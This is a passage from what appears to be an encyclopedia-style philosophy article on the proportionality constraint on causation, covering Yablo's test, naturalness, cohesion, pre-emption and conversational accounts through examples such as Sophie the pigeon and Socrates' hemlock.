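In the matching model, the effect depends on whether someone's inner state fits the environment, and much less on what the state or the environment is like. Yablo imagines winning a prize on a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He believes, for example, that salty snacks make people thirsty, and they do. If the facts had been different and his beliefs had changed with them, he would still have won. His particular beliefs and the particular facts are therefore too specific to be the proportional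 cause, which is that his beliefs were correct.

The outside world clearly matters here, since someone in the same inner state could lose if the correct answers were different. But the effect, winning a prize, also extends beyond his body. His inner state may still be enough to explain why he said those words, though not why they won him the prize.

The tracking model concerns matches that persist as circumstances change. In Timothy Williamson's example, someone keeps digging because he knows that a mine contains gold. A true belief without knowledge might not have kept him digging, because he could have inferred it from the false belief that the gold was in one particular spot, when it was elsewhere in the mine. He would then be liable to find that spot empty, lose his belief and stop.

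Ordinary proportionality applies to this example because believing something is a more general version of knowing it. If the miner had believed that the mine contained gold without knowing it, he might have given up. The belief doesn't screen off the knowledge from his continued digging, so it is not enough. The belief might be enough for a single swing of the pickaxe, because he would not yet have had a chance to discover his mistake. Knowledge has an advantage when the behaviour continues while he learns more about the mine.

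### The coin and its value

Counterfactual tests have trouble excluding factors that accompany a real cause without contributing anything. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* calls this problem "piggybacking". Suppose the proposed cause of Sophie's pecking is that the target was red and black holes exist. Black holes exist in all the situations we normally consider, so in those situations this conjunction is true exactly when the target is red. It therefore meets List and Menzies's two conditions as well as red does. Yablo's test excludes it, because Sophie would still have pecked at a red target in a universe without black holes.

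Verónica Gómez Sánchez has described a case that also causes trouble for Yablo's test. A coin falls and makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. Its size and shape caused the sound, and its monetary value had nothing to do with it. Let V be the coin's having that value and E its making that sound. Mints give coins of different values different sizes or shapes, and this practice is stable. If the coin had been worth a different amount, it would therefore have had a slightly different size or shape and made a different sound:

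¬V □→ ¬E

So the sound depends counterfactually on the coin's value. J. R. Kazez had used a similar example against counterfactual theories in 1995.

The coin's size and shape screen off its value from the sound, since a coin with the same size and shape but another value would sound the same. But they are not a more general version of the value, because a mint could have made coins of that value in another shape, or a more specific version, because it could have given the same size and shape to a coin worth more. So the test does not compare them. Yablo used the same reasoning to keep the inner state from ruling out Oscar's thin belief as a cause, and it seems to keep the size and shape from ruling out the coin's value too.

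He could reply by counting conjunctions as more specific versions of their conjuncts, as his 2001 formula allows. The coin's having its value together with its actual size and shape would then be a more specific version of its having that value. If the coin had had the value without that size and shape, it would have made a different sound, so the value does not screen off the conjunction and is not enough for the sound. Oscar's belief does screen off its conjunction with his being in S, because if he had believed there was water in the glass without being in S, he would still have reached for it.

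This reply fails if we change the example slightly. Suppose the mint issues coins of this value in two shapes that happen to make the same sound. If this coin had had the same value but a different shape, it would have had the other of these two shapes and made the same sound. Its value now screens off the conjunction but still contributes nothing to the sound.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* suggests that a definition based on causal sufficiency would handle the coin better, as long as there is some sense in which the coin's size and shape are sufficient for the sound and its value is not. A fine-grained notion of causal law might provide that sense, because the laws of sound involve size and shape but not money.

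Oscar's case would then depend on whether psychology has laws that mention what people believe. If it is a psychological law that people who want water and believe there is some in front of them reach for it, the content of Oscar's belief differs from the coin's value in the relevant way. If the only laws concern inner states, the content may accompany those states just as the coin's value accompanies its shape. The belief could then pass Yablo's test without its content contributing anything to his reaching for the water.

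## Does the principle reject ordinary causes?

If the coin's value passes Yablo's test, the test is too lenient. Critics have more often complained that it is too strict, because many events that everyone would call causes fail it. McDonald, who holds that all genuine causes are proportional, mentions two such complaints among the "supposedly lethal" objections to that view, namely that the principle seems to accept only very general causes and that it seems to accept disjunctions.

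### Hemlock, poison and Lucy's rock

Yablo used Socrates to show that drinking hemlock was proportional to his death and guzzling it was not. Thomas Bontly turned the example against him in 2005. If Socrates had drunk some other lethal poison, he would still have died:

(poison & ¬hemlock) □→ death

Drinking a lethal poison is a more general version of drinking hemlock, so it screens off the hemlock just as the drinking screens off the guzzling. The hemlock was therefore not required, and on the strict view it did not cause Socrates' death. On the same view, drinking a lethal poison did not cause it either, because he would also have died if he had done anything else fatal. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, calls the resulting causal statements "anaemic". An example is "Doing something fatal caused his death", which is true but tells us almost nothing.

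Yablo discussed a similar case in "Cause and Essence". Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle and destroys it. Any object with enough momentum would have done the same, so the more general event of some such object hitting the castle screens off Lucy's dropping the rock, and Lucy is no longer part of the cause. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports Carolina Sartorio's worry that if particular people drop out of causes in this way, causation loses its connection with moral responsibility.

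Disjunctive causes make the problem worse. Sophie pecks at red targets, but according to Franklin-Hall she would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. Let D be the event that at least one of these things happens or a red target is presented. If D had occurred without a red target, she would still have pecked. D therefore screens off the red target, and by the same reasoning D should be expanded to include everything that would make her peck.

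The same reasoning applies to the woman's pain. She would also have winced at a mouthful of lemon juice, so "pain or lemon juice" screens off the pain. An argument that ranks the pain above its realiser, P, is of little use if it also ranks "pain or lemon juice" above the pain.

### Trading proportionality against naturalness

Yablo answered in 2003 that we trade proportionality off against naturalness. A natural property, in David Lewis's sense, marks a real similarity among the things that have it. Being red is fairly natural, and being red or edible is less so. Vaassen describes a stricter version, on which the search for a proportional cause should never lead from a more natural candidate to a less natural one. On either version, we can stop at being red instead of going on to being red or edible.

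Whether this works for pain depends on how we measure naturalness. On one measure, which goes back to Lewis, a property is more natural the shorter its definition is in a language that names only perfectly natural properties, such as the spin of a quark. Vaassen applies this to Dougie, who puts on a hat because his calendar says it is Friday. A rival candidate for the cause is that the calendar says it is Friday or a burglar is forcing him to wear a hat at gunpoint. Defining "the calendar says it is Friday" in this language would take an enormous number of words, but defining the rival would presumably take all of those words and more, so the rival is less natural.

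The same measure could count against mental causes. If pain can be defined in physical terms only by listing its realisers, its definition includes the definition of P and much more. P would then be more natural than the pain. Yablo wants to move from P to the pain, and the stricter rule would forbid this.

Vaassen also mentions measures based on the part a property plays in scientific explanation or in real patterns. Pain does better on these, since it helps to explain winces, resolutions and visits to the doctor, while "pain or lemon juice" explains little except winces. Jäger's judgement that pain is at least as natural as its detailed realisers is plausible on these measures, but much less plausible on Lewis's.

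Some philosophers of science, including Woodward and Franklin-Hall, object that naturalness is too mysterious or too metaphysical to use here. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* replies that it is no more problematic than laws or counterfactuals, which theories of causation routinely use. A more serious problem is that naturalness often fails to give the result we want. Being a lethal poison is not obviously less natural than being hemlock. In Lucy's case, naturalness may even favour the wrong candidate, because momentum is a quantity in physics and Lucy is not.

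Naturalness can also depend on facts that have nothing to do with the effect. Suppose trainers have taught a pigeon to peck at red things and at yellow things, and they show it a red target. "The target was red or yellow" seems a needlessly disjunctive cause of the peck. Then physicists discover that all and only red or yellow things reflect a special kind of photon. Being red or yellow turns out to be quite natural, but the pigeon's eye detects only the light's frequency, not the kind of photon. The discovery should not make the disjunction a better candidate for the cause. This example from *Part II* illustrates Gómez Sánchez's complaint that naturalness is too sensitive to fundamental structure.

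### Cohesion

Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, argues that neither naturalness nor a better choice of variables or contrasts can solve the problem without the notion of cohesion. A property is cohesive if the different ways of having it are suitably similar. Rubenstein defines this through the similarity structure of a space of properties, such as colours. One can pass gradually from any red to any other red without leaving red, but passing gradually from red to yellow requires going through orange. "Red or yellow" therefore has a gap, and this does not depend on what physicists discover about photons.

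One could make this exact by requiring a continuous path between any two ways of having the property, or by measuring how similar those ways are on average. The two methods can give different results. On a colour wheel of 360 degrees, two hues picked at random from a continuous band 100 degrees wide are about 33 degrees apart on average. If they are picked from two bands, each 5 degrees wide, with a gap of 15 degrees between them, the average is about 11 degrees. Measured by average similarity, the two separate bands would be more cohesive than the single one. Requiring continuous paths gives the more intuitive result.

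One also has to choose the space in which similarity is measured. Strevens, in *Depth*, looks for cohesion in the physical processes that lead from a cause to its effect, and takes the similarities from fundamental physics. One attraction is that if a pigeon's brain processed dark shades quite differently from light ones, it might be reasonable to say that the target's dark red made the pigeon peck, even though a light red would have done so too. But human pain and octopus pain may involve very different physical processes, in which case pain would be as disjunctive as "red or food".

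Rubenstein allows the similarities to come from a higher-level science and its laws. Pains of at least five out of ten probably form a continuous region in a space of sensations, however varied their realisers are. Brian Weatherson likewise holds that a good explanation in a special science has to be cohesive from the point of view of that science, whatever the underlying mechanisms. This fits how psychologists and economists explain things. However, an opponent who doubts that psychological properties have any effects may ask why psychological similarity should help decide what the causes are. An answer would need a reason to take psychological laws seriously that does not already assume mental causation.

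Cohesion handles Franklin-Hall's list well, since red targets and tickles are not close together in any obvious space. It helps less with the Socrates case. Hemlock kills by paralysing the breathing muscles and cyanide by preventing cells from using oxygen, so "some poison" is not very cohesive if we compare processes. But "some poison that paralyses the breathing muscles" is cohesive, and it still screens off the hemlock. In Lucy's case, the objects that would have destroyed the castle differ continuously in mass and speed, so cohesion gives no reason to keep her in the cause.

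A complete ban on disjunctive candidates would also create a problem, as a case of Sartorio's illustrates. The Prince of Wales eats biscuits instead of watering a plant, and gets a stomach ache. If he had watered the plant, he would not have eaten the biscuits, so the ache depends on his failure to water it. Yablo's test rightly excludes this failure as too general to be enough for the ache, because if the Prince had neither watered the plant nor eaten biscuits, he would have been fine. Now suppose that without the biscuits he would have gone for a walk, which would also have given him a stomach ache. The failure to water the plant then screens off the eating, but it still does not screen off the disjunction of eating biscuits or going for a walk. If we refuse to consider that disjunction, we lose our reason to exclude the failure.

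Sartorio also argues that some causes really are disjunctive. Both points support weighing cohesion against proportionality, so that a disjunctive candidate can count as a cause when no cohesive one is proportional. The principle then needs a rule for weighing the two, and nobody has given an exact one.

### Relative to which candidates?

Touborg takes up another suggestion from "Cause and Essence", one that Yablo did not develop later. The definitions of "required" and "enough" refer to all more general and more specific versions of a cause. Touborg limits them to the versions in a domain, a set of events under consideration.

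If the domain contains no more general version of drinking hemlock, drinking hemlock is automatically required for Socrates' death, but it stops being required if we add drinking poison to the domain. On Touborg's view, causation itself is relative to a domain, and the context usually supplies one. "Drinking hemlock caused his death" and "drinking poison caused his death" can therefore both be true in different contexts.

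Touborg uses what Lewis called accommodation to explain how the context changes. If Tom says "My sister is picking me up at the station", people who did not know he had a sister assume that he has one. In the same way, people who hear that hemlock caused Socrates' death leave out the candidates that would make the statement false.

One objection to this is that the principle no longer excludes anything, since one can make almost any candidate proportional by removing its rivals from the domain. Touborg gives two answers. First, when someone asks whether Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet, red or coloured, all three are in the domain, and only red is proportional. Second, no domain makes both hemlock and poison proportional to the death, so the two did not overdetermine it.

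Touborg's account also explains a reaction that Cei Maslen has described. In the overloaded platform case, people readily accept that the weight's being 1,600 kg caused the collapse until someone suggests that its being more than 1,000 kg did. On Touborg's account, the suggestion enlarges the domain, which makes the original statement false.

Socrates' case fits this pattern less well. Vaassen imagines someone saying that Socrates drank hemlock and not cyanide, bromide or any other poison, and that drinking hemlock caused him to die. The causal claim still sounds true, even though the speaker has just mentioned other poisons. Touborg can reply that listeners still exclude the more general event from the domain. But if accommodation can either include or exclude that event after someone mentions an alternative, it predicts little about what people will accept.

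The account is more informative about why we choose one domain over another. An engineer who wants to prevent another collapse should consider the more general candidate, because it indicates which weights to avoid. A historian may care more about how Socrates actually died, and so leave "some poison" out of the domain. Someone who wants to know whom to blame for the sandcastle needs a domain that includes Lucy but not the anonymous falling object. This answers Sartorio's worry about responsibility, which neither naturalness nor cohesion did.

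For the woman's wince, Touborg's account gives Yablo's verdict if the domain includes both the pain and P. But if a neurologist considers only physical events, the domain may leave out the pain, and then P can be the cause. The neurologist and the woman could both be right about what made her wince, although neither statement would be true in the other's context.

### Keeping only half of the principle

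Only the requirement that a cause contain nothing superfluous rules out the hemlock as a cause, so Vaassen proposes the simpler solution of dropping "required" and keeping "enough". A cause may then contain more detail than the effect needs, but not less. Dougie's calendar can cause him to wear a hat both by showing a Friday and by showing a weekday. But showing a weekday still does not cause him to wear boots, because he wears them only on Fridays.

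Vaassen supports this with work by Christopher Hitchcock and others on why people care about causes. We want to know about causes because their connection with their effects holds when circumstances change. Drinking coffee, for example, makes someone cheerful at most times of day and in most places, but it is followed by sunrise only if the person happens to drink it just before dawn. By this standard, the target's being scarlet can be a cause of Sophie's peck, since a scarlet target makes her peck in a wide variety of situations. Its being coloured cannot, since a coloured target makes her peck only if it happens to be red.

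In an apparent counterexample, Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock. It seems true that her throw broke the window, but the throw seems too general to count as a cause under the principle, since the window would have survived if she had thrown a marshmallow. Vaassen replies that "her throw" normally refers to her throwing a rock. If we insist that it means only the throwing motion, whatever she threw, the claim no longer seems true. The same reply does not work for the "required" condition, since "drinking hemlock" still seems to name a cause when we insist that it means drinking hemlock and nothing more general.

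The proposal removes the conflict with ordinary judgements about Socrates and Lucy. But it also removes Yablo's reason for preferring the pain to P, which was that P contains more than the wince required. Whether the principle rejects ordinary causes then depends entirely on whether those causes are enough for their effects.

### The blindfold and the gardener

Sophie would not have pecked if she had been blindfolded or held still. So if conjunctions count as more specific versions of their conjuncts, the appearance of the red target is not enough. A better candidate for the cause is B, the conjunctive event in which a red target appears and she has no blindfold on.

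Jäger accepts this result, as he does for Sophie's freedom to move, because he uses proportionality only to choose the right level of detail, not to separate causes from background conditions. On his view, the absence of a blindfold is part of the whole cause, and the red target is a contributing cause.

To apply this, we need to tell a difference of level from a difference in background conditions. Scarlet and B are both stronger than red, since each guarantees red and red guarantees neither. But scarlet is a way of being red, while B adds a separate fact to red, as being red and round does.

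Vaassen would rather exclude the conjunction. Dougie would not have put on a hat if there had been none in his flat, so one could propose that the cause was the calendar's showing Friday and a hat's being available. Vaassen regards this as less natural than the calendar's showing Friday alone, for the same reasons that apply to the disjunction with the burglar. The objection does not rule out the woman's pain on either view. Jäger counts it as part of a whole cause that includes working facial nerves, and Vaassen's view allows it to be the cause without them.

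Omissions are harder because the result depends heavily on which background conditions we hold fixed. A plant dies because its gardener did not water it. The Queen of England did not water it either, and it would have lived if she had. Phil Dowe pointed out in 2010 that proportionality seems to explain why the Queen is not to blame. Her omission is more general than the fact that nobody watered the plant, and it is not enough for the plant's death because the plant would have lived if someone else had watered it. But the gardener's omission fails for the same reason, as Dowe acknowledged, and only the fact that nobody watered the plant passes the test.

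We could hold fixed that nobody except the gardener was going to water the plant. The gardener's not watering it would then amount to nobody's watering it, so the gardener's omission would be enough. If we instead held fixed that nobody except the Queen was going to water it, her omission would be enough. We have good reasons to choose the first assumption, such as that watering plants is the gardener's job, but these reasons come from our expectations of gardeners and queens, not from proportionality. Sara Bernstein has also questioned whether nobody's watering the plant is a more specific version of the Queen's not watering it. If it is not, the principle does not even exclude the Queen's omission.

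### Targets that kill pigeons

Jäger's reply works for the blindfold because the blindfold is separate from the target. Vaassen mentions a possibility that is not separate. The laws of physics permit some extremely improbable arrangements of particles. In a few of the arrangements that would make up a red target, the target ejects a particle with enough momentum to kill Sophie before she can peck. Call a presentation of a red target normal if this does not happen. If a red target had appeared but the presentation had not been normal, Sophie would have died without pecking:

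(red & ¬normal) □→ ¬peck

The normal presentation of a red target is a more specific version of the presentation of a red target, and the two differ in how the target is made up. The problem is therefore about the level of specificity, which proportionality should settle. By Yablo's test, the presentation of a red target is not enough.

Almost any everyday cause faces the same objection. Some arrangement of particles in the woman's brain would presumably give her the same pain and then destroy the nerve to her face before she could wince. So pain alone is not enough for the wince, and pain with a normal realiser is a better candidate for its cause. The objection also threatens the half of the principle that Vaassen keeps. Vaassen sets such cases aside as a general difficulty for theories of counterfactuals and causation.

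*Part II* suggests treating normality as a background condition. The red target would then be enough for the effect, but a fact about the target's makeup would be part of the background, and someone could abuse this freedom. In the earlier example, a device would have blocked the woman's wince unless her pain occurred through P. If we could hold fixed that the pain occurred through P, the pain would be enough for the wince even if no other realiser could have produced it. We would therefore need a reason to hold normality fixed but not P.

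*Part II* also suggests leaving abnormal arrangements out of the possibilities we consider. No relevant situation would then include a red target that appeared abnormally, so the conditional "if a red target had appeared abnormally, Sophie would still have pecked" would be vacuously true, and red would screen off the normal presentation. This gives the right result, and it has a natural justification because the arrangements are so improbable.

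Improbability helps even more if proportionality comes in degrees. Suppose one red target in 10²⁰ would kill Sophie. The probability of a peck is then very slightly higher given a normal red target than given a red target, so a strict probabilistic test would still separate the two. But the difference is far too small to matter, and Kinney and Lombrozo have argued for ignoring such small differences. By contrast, a pigeon that pecks only at orangey reds would ignore many of the reds her trainers might show her. For her, specifying orangey red rather than red makes a large difference to the probability of a peck, so the extra detail is worth including. Yablo's all-or-nothing definition cannot distinguish these cases.

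### Billy and the broken window

Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. Billy is standing next to her with his own rock, and he would have thrown it if she hadn't. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one event causes the effect and thereby prevents a back-up from causing it. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window.

To throw the rock, Suzy had to touch it, so her touching the rock is a more general event than her throwing it. If she had touched it without throwing it, Billy would have thrown his, and the window would still have broken:

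(touch & ¬throw) □→ break

Suzy's touching the rock therefore screens off her throwing it, and the throw was not required. Jäger proves that an effect depends on any cause that is required for it, which makes the difficulty more general. The window would have broken whatever Suzy had done, so nothing she did was required for it to break.

Yablo observed in note 60 of "Mental Causation" that redundant causes of this kind are a problem for proportionality as a constraint on causation. This is probably one reason he said that we should normally prefer the more proportional candidate, not that only proportional candidates are causes.

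Someone's throwing a rock, where "someone" means Suzy or Billy, does pass the test. The window would have broken if either of them had thrown, and not if neither had. But Neil McDonnell has pointed out that this answer makes the whole problem of pre-emption disappear, which is implausible. Touborg illustrates this with a version in which both children throw, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. A theory of causation should distinguish Suzy's throw, which broke the window, from Billy's, which didn't, but the strict principle rejects both as causes.

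Woodward's earlier version of proportionality faces a dilemma here. Suppose the cause variable has two values, one for Suzy throwing and one for her not throwing. A rule on which the window breaks in both cases is accurate but not parsimonious, because both values have the same result. A rule on which the window breaks only when Suzy throws is parsimonious but inaccurate.

Even without a back-up, a cause may be more than sufficient for its effect. In J. L. Mackie's example, a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, though half of the sledgehammer would have been enough. Whenever the whole hammer hits the chestnut, some half of it does, so the more general event is that some half hits the chestnut. This event screens off the blow of the whole hammer and is also sufficient for the flattening. Replacing screening off with causal sufficiency therefore does not help here, although it may help with Suzy,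 since touching a rock is hardly sufficient to break a window.

### What survives redundancy

One response is to hold fixed the fact that Billy, the back-up, did not throw. If Suzy had then only touched her rock, the window would have stayed whole, so her throw was required. Many theories that represent causes by variables hold events on other paths fixed in this way, which makes the move less arbitrary here than it was for the idle device in the woman's face. The response does not help when both rocks hit the window at the same instant, because holding Billy's part fixed then means that his rock still hits it. Sartorio suggests that in some cases of overdetermination, we should follow proportionality and say that the cause is disjunctive.

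Another possibility is to leave redundancy to a different theory. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that Mackie's account of causation gives the best treatment of pre-emption. Mackie held that a cause is typically an "inus" condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suzy's throw, together with the rock's weight, its direction and the absence of obstacles, was sufficient for the window to break. Without the throw, the other conditions on this list would not have been sufficient. This test does not depend on what Billy would have done. Strevens thinks Mackie's account has other problems and revises it drastically, but keeps its treatment of pre-emption.

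Once the other theory has identified Suzy's throw as a cause, proportionality could determine how much detail to include in describing it. For example, if she could not have hit the window with her left hand, it matters that she threw with her right.

Vaassen's half of the principle does not reject ordinary causes either. If Suzy had thrown her rock at a slightly different angle, the window would still have broken, so her throw was enough. But in the version where both children throw, Billy's throw was enough too, because the window would have broken no matter exactly how he had thrown. So the condition is only necessary for causation, as Vaassen intends, and something else has to rule out Billy's throw as a cause.

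The woman's pain may also have a back-up. Suppose that if her toe had not hurt, the loud crack of the table leg would have startled her into wincing. Her pain was then not required for the wince, just as Suzy's throw was not required for the window to break, and her merely being awake screens the pain off. If we hold fixed that the noise did not startle her, the pain is required again, and it still screens off its realiser, P. A defender of Yablo can therefore keep the comparison between the pain and P, but cannot use proportionality alone to decide whether the pain was a cause at all.

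## Is proportionality about causation, explanation or conversation?

Someone who has watched Sophie, the pigeon trained to peck at red, might say "The scarlet colour of the target made her peck." People who know about her training tend to think something is wrong with this sentence. It might be false, it might be true but a poor explanation of the peck, or it might be true and well supported but misleading to say.

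The choice affects how we judge a claim about the woman who stubbed her toe. Suppose a neurologist says that her exact firing pattern, P, made her wince. If excess detail makes a causal claim false, the neurologist is mistaken. If it only makes for a poor explanation, the neurologist is right, but citing her pain would explain the wince better. If it is only a conversational fault, it may not be a fault when the neurologist is talking to a colleague. Harbecke (2021), in *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept*, asks which kind of constraint proportionality is under several leading theories of causation.

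### One event or two?

On one view, the sentence about scarlet is false and the sentence about red is true, which would explain why people prefer the second. Strevens, List and Menzies, and McDonald all hold versions of this view, but it requires a particular account of events.

If causation is a relation between two things, a cause and an effect, then whether it holds cannot depend on how we refer to them. If the dentist broke a window and the dentist is the mayor's brother, then the mayor's brother broke it. Likewise, if "the target's being red" and "the target's being scarlet" refer to the same event, swapping one phrase for the other cannot make a true causal claim false. For only one of the two claims to be true, the phrases must refer to two different candidate causes, in the same target at the same time.

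Several theories allow the target's being red and its being scarlet to be distinct causes. Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so events that involve different properties are different events. For Yablo, events that coincide can still be distinct because they differ in their essences. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, one could also take causes to be facts or instances of properties. Taking them to be instances separates the two causes only if the target's redness and its scarletness are two instances, and a philosopher who identifies a pain with its neural realiser, as Tiehen does, may well say they are one. On Davidson's view, by contrast, there was one event with two descriptions, so if it is true that the target's being red caused the behaviour, it is also true that its being scarlet did.

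Jonathan Schaffer's contrastive theory, which treats causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and an alternative to each, offers a way around this. The two phrases might refer to one event but bring different alternatives to mind, green for "red" and crimson for "scarlet". One sentence could then be true and the other false. But proportionality would constrain only what people express with causal sentences, not the causal relation itself.

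The main difficulty with treating disproportionate causal claims as false is that many ordinary ones are disproportionate, such as the claim that hemlock killed Socrates. In Shapiro and Sober's example, which Woodward discusses on The Brains Blog, a quantity Y depends on another quantity X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 merely because Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Similarly, if we ignore air resistance and the height of the thrower, a ball thrown at 30 degrees lands as far away as one thrown at 60 degrees with the same speed. Yet when someone throws a ball at 30 degrees, it seems true that it landed where it did because they threw it at that angle.

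A defender can refuse to count "30 or 60 degrees" as a rival cause because it is disjunctive. That works for the ball example, but it doesn't obviously work for the hemlock example, since "a lethal poison" is a fairly natural category.

### Explaining without causing

Jackson and Pettit accept that the more specific state is the cause, but argue that the more general one can still explain the effect. In their concert example, Fred's cough caused the conductor's annoyance, but the fact that someone coughed explains it. They call this a program explanation, by analogy with computers. A program ensures that a machine will go through some suitable series of electrical states, and those states physically produce the result. Similarly, the fact that someone coughed ensured that there was some particular cough to annoy the conductor. From this fact we also learn that anybody's cough would have had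 the same result, which we do not learn from hearing about Fred.

In Sophie's case, the target's being red ensured that it had some shade that would make her peck, and that shade made her do so. This accounts for the preference for citing red without denying that scarlet caused the peck.

On this view, the pain would explain the wince only by ensuring that some suitable neural state was present to cause it, which is less than Yablo wanted. The distinction between causing an effect and ensuring that a cause is present is also unstable. Scarlet comes in many exact shades, so the target's being scarlet may only have ensured that one of them was present. Unless there is a reason to stop at a less specific level, only the most specific states will be causes, and everything people normally cite as a cause will be part of a program explanation.

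Woodward avoids this by counting both properties as causes and using proportionality only to rank true causal claims. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* quotes Woodward as saying that proportionality is pragmatic in the sense that it has "a means/ends rationale", but not in the sense that it depends on particular people's interests. Anyone who wants to control when Sophie pecks is better off knowing that she responds to red.

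Woodward's view differs from a purely conversational one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that, on his view, context only settles which alternatives a "why" question is about. Once they are settled, how good an answer is doesn't depend on who is asking.

The line between falsity and poor explanation is less clear. Strevens takes causal claims to assert that one thing explains another. If he is right, a causal claim that fails to explain is false. Woodward thinks every true causal claim explains the effect to some degree, so for him a disproportionate claim can be true but explain the effect poorly.

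### The Prince's biscuit

Weslake's *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation* (2013) gives the best argument for treating proportionality as a condition on explanation rather than causation. The argument uses two versions of Sartorio's story in which the Prince of Wales eats a biscuit instead of watering a plant.

In the first version, he would have watered the plant if he had not eaten the biscuit. The plant's death therefore depends on his eating the biscuit, but it sounds wrong to say this killed the plant. In the second, if he had not eaten the biscuit, he would have gone for a walk and got a stomach ache anyway, though he would have been fine if he had watered the plant or gone to the theatre. The ache therefore depends on his not watering the plant, but it sounds wrong to say this omission caused it.

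Weslake first tries to exclude both claims by revising Yablo's test. We consider every alternative worth taking seriously, including the theatre, rather than only what the Prince would have done without the biscuit. He could have gone to the theatre, leaving the plant unwatered but getting no ache, so failing to water it was not enough for the ache. Eating the biscuit was too specific for the plant's death, because the plant would have died whatever he did instead of watering it.

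The revised test gives the right results for these two claims, but it still favours the disjunction of everything that would have produced the effect, a problem that Weslake calls cheap sufficiency. This does not refute the test, which Weslake had proposed only as a sufficient condition for causation, but it does make the test useless for identifying ordinary causes.

He therefore accepts that both of the odd claims are true. People resist making them, he argues, because a speaker who does so implies that no better causal explanation is available. He compares explanations in two respects:

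- Abstraction: one explanation is more abstract than another if it applies in every possible situation where the other does, and in some where the other does not.
- Sensitivity: a dependence is sensitive to the extent that it would have failed if circumstances had been different. Less sensitive dependences make for better explanations.

The omission explains the plant's death better than the biscuit does, since it is more abstract and less sensitive. But the biscuit better explains the ache. Although the omission is more abstract, the ache depended on it only because the Prince happened to eat a biscuit instead of doing something harmless.

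Sophie's case works in the same way. Red is more abstract than scarlet, and coloured is more abstract still, but her pecking depends on the target's being coloured only if the colour happens to be red. Red is therefore the best compromise, although all three properties made a difference to the peck.

Weslake admits that this account also faces the problem that adding unrelated alternatives can make an explanation more abstract while keeping it sufficient. He holds that abstraction makes explanations better, so he has to say why "a red target, or food, or a tickle under the chin" is not a better explanation of the peck than "a red target". If people merely happened to like abstraction up to a point, psychologists could find that point and nobody would need to justify it. Franklin-Hall makes the same complaint about Woodward's theory, which she thinks either gives no reason to prefer high-level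 explanations or supports ones so general that they are almost empty.

### Saying more than is needed

A simpler proposal is that people avoid the sentence about scarlet because of a general rule of conversation. *Proportionality, causation, and exclusion* (Bontly, 2005) draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, which is roughly to say as much as the conversation requires and no more. Listeners expect speakers to follow this maxim and interpret them on that basis. If a hotel clerk announces that guests with red hair may use the pool, people will assume that other guests may not, although the clerk has not said so. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature.

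In the same way, a speaker who mentions scarlet falsely suggests that the shade mattered, though the sentence itself can be true. Bontly's proposal needs no special theory of events, since a misleading description and a harmless one can describe the same event.

One of Grice's tests for an implicature is whether a speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "Hemlock killed Socrates, though any other deadly poison would have done so too" passes easily. "The scarlet colour made Sophie peck, though any red would have" is a little odd, but it does not seem contradictory.

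Causes that are too general do worse on this test. Suppose Dougie wears boots only on Fridays, and he put them on after his calendar showed that it was Friday. "He put on his boots because it was a weekday, though he wouldn't have on any weekday but Friday" sounds like a retraction. The conversational reading therefore fits causes that are too detailed better than causes that are too general.

Bontly also has to explain why people who hear that hemlock killed Socrates do not conclude that other poisons would have failed. A plausible answer is that they want to know which poison it was for its own sake, so naming it serves a purpose in the conversation, whereas giving the exact shade of a pigeon's target rarely does.

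*Part I* reports Cei Maslen's objection that the sentence about scarlet may not contain more information than the sentence about red. "The target was scarlet" tells us more than "the target was red", but the causal sentences are different. If causes have to be sufficient for their effects in the circumstances, "its being red made her peck" conveys that any red target would have made her peck, and "its being scarlet made her peck" does not. Each causal sentence then contains information that the other lacks, so it is unclear whether the speaker who mentions scarlet has said too much.

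Bontly could answer that this speaker has said too little, which also breaks Grice's maxim. Listeners need to know what Sophie responds to, and the sentence about scarlet leaves part of that out. But this answer assumes that a causal claim is true only if the cause was sufficient. "Its being coloured made her peck" would then be false, not just misleading. Grice's maxim would explain what is wrong with giving too much detail, while a condition on causation itself would rule out giving too little. This is close to Vaassen's proposal to keep only the half of proportionality that requires a cause to be sufficient for its effect.

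### Misleading contrasts

Maslen (2009), in *Proportionality and the Metaphysics of Causation*, discusses someone injured in the street. "Being hit by a red bus" seems too detailed as the cause of the injury, "being hit" not detailed enough, and "being hit by a bus" about right. She considers whether people name causes loosely and whether they have contrasts in mind. In her later chapter, *Pragmatic Explanations of the Proportionality Constraint on Causation*, she concludes that contrasts best explain the preference.

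On this account, "C caused E" is true if the contrastive claim holds for some relevant alternatives to C and E. The target's being scarlet rather than green made Sophie peck rather than not peck, so the sentence about scarlet is true. But mentioning the shade suggests a contrast with other reds, and it is false that she pecked because the target was scarlet rather than crimson. Saying "red" makes the intended contrast clear.

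This avoids the question of which sentence contains more information and explains why people sometimes accept the more specific one. If the trainers own only a scarlet target and a green one, nobody is likely to think of crimson, so mentioning scarlet doesn't mislead anyone.

The account has trouble with causes that are too general. "Its being coloured made her peck" suggests a contrast with being colourless, and the corresponding contrastive claim is true, because she would have ignored a colourless target. The sentence therefore suggests nothing misleading, and the account cannot explain why it sounds wrong. Maslen denies that there is a real preference against such causes, but the case of the Prince's stomach ache suggests that there is. He would have avoided the ache if he had watered the plant, so the obvious contrastive claim is true, yet people still resist saying that he got the ache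 because he did not water it.

The idea that causal claims are contrastive does not clearly favour the conversational reading either. In *Against proportionality* (2012), Shapiro and Sober use it to criticise proportionality both as a condition on truth and as a rule of conversation.

### What makes the plants bloom

Psychologists have studied whether people look for causes at the right level of generality. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, proposed that people settle on the level at which a cause makes the greatest difference to the probability of its effect. They measured this difference, which they call the contrast, as:

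ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)

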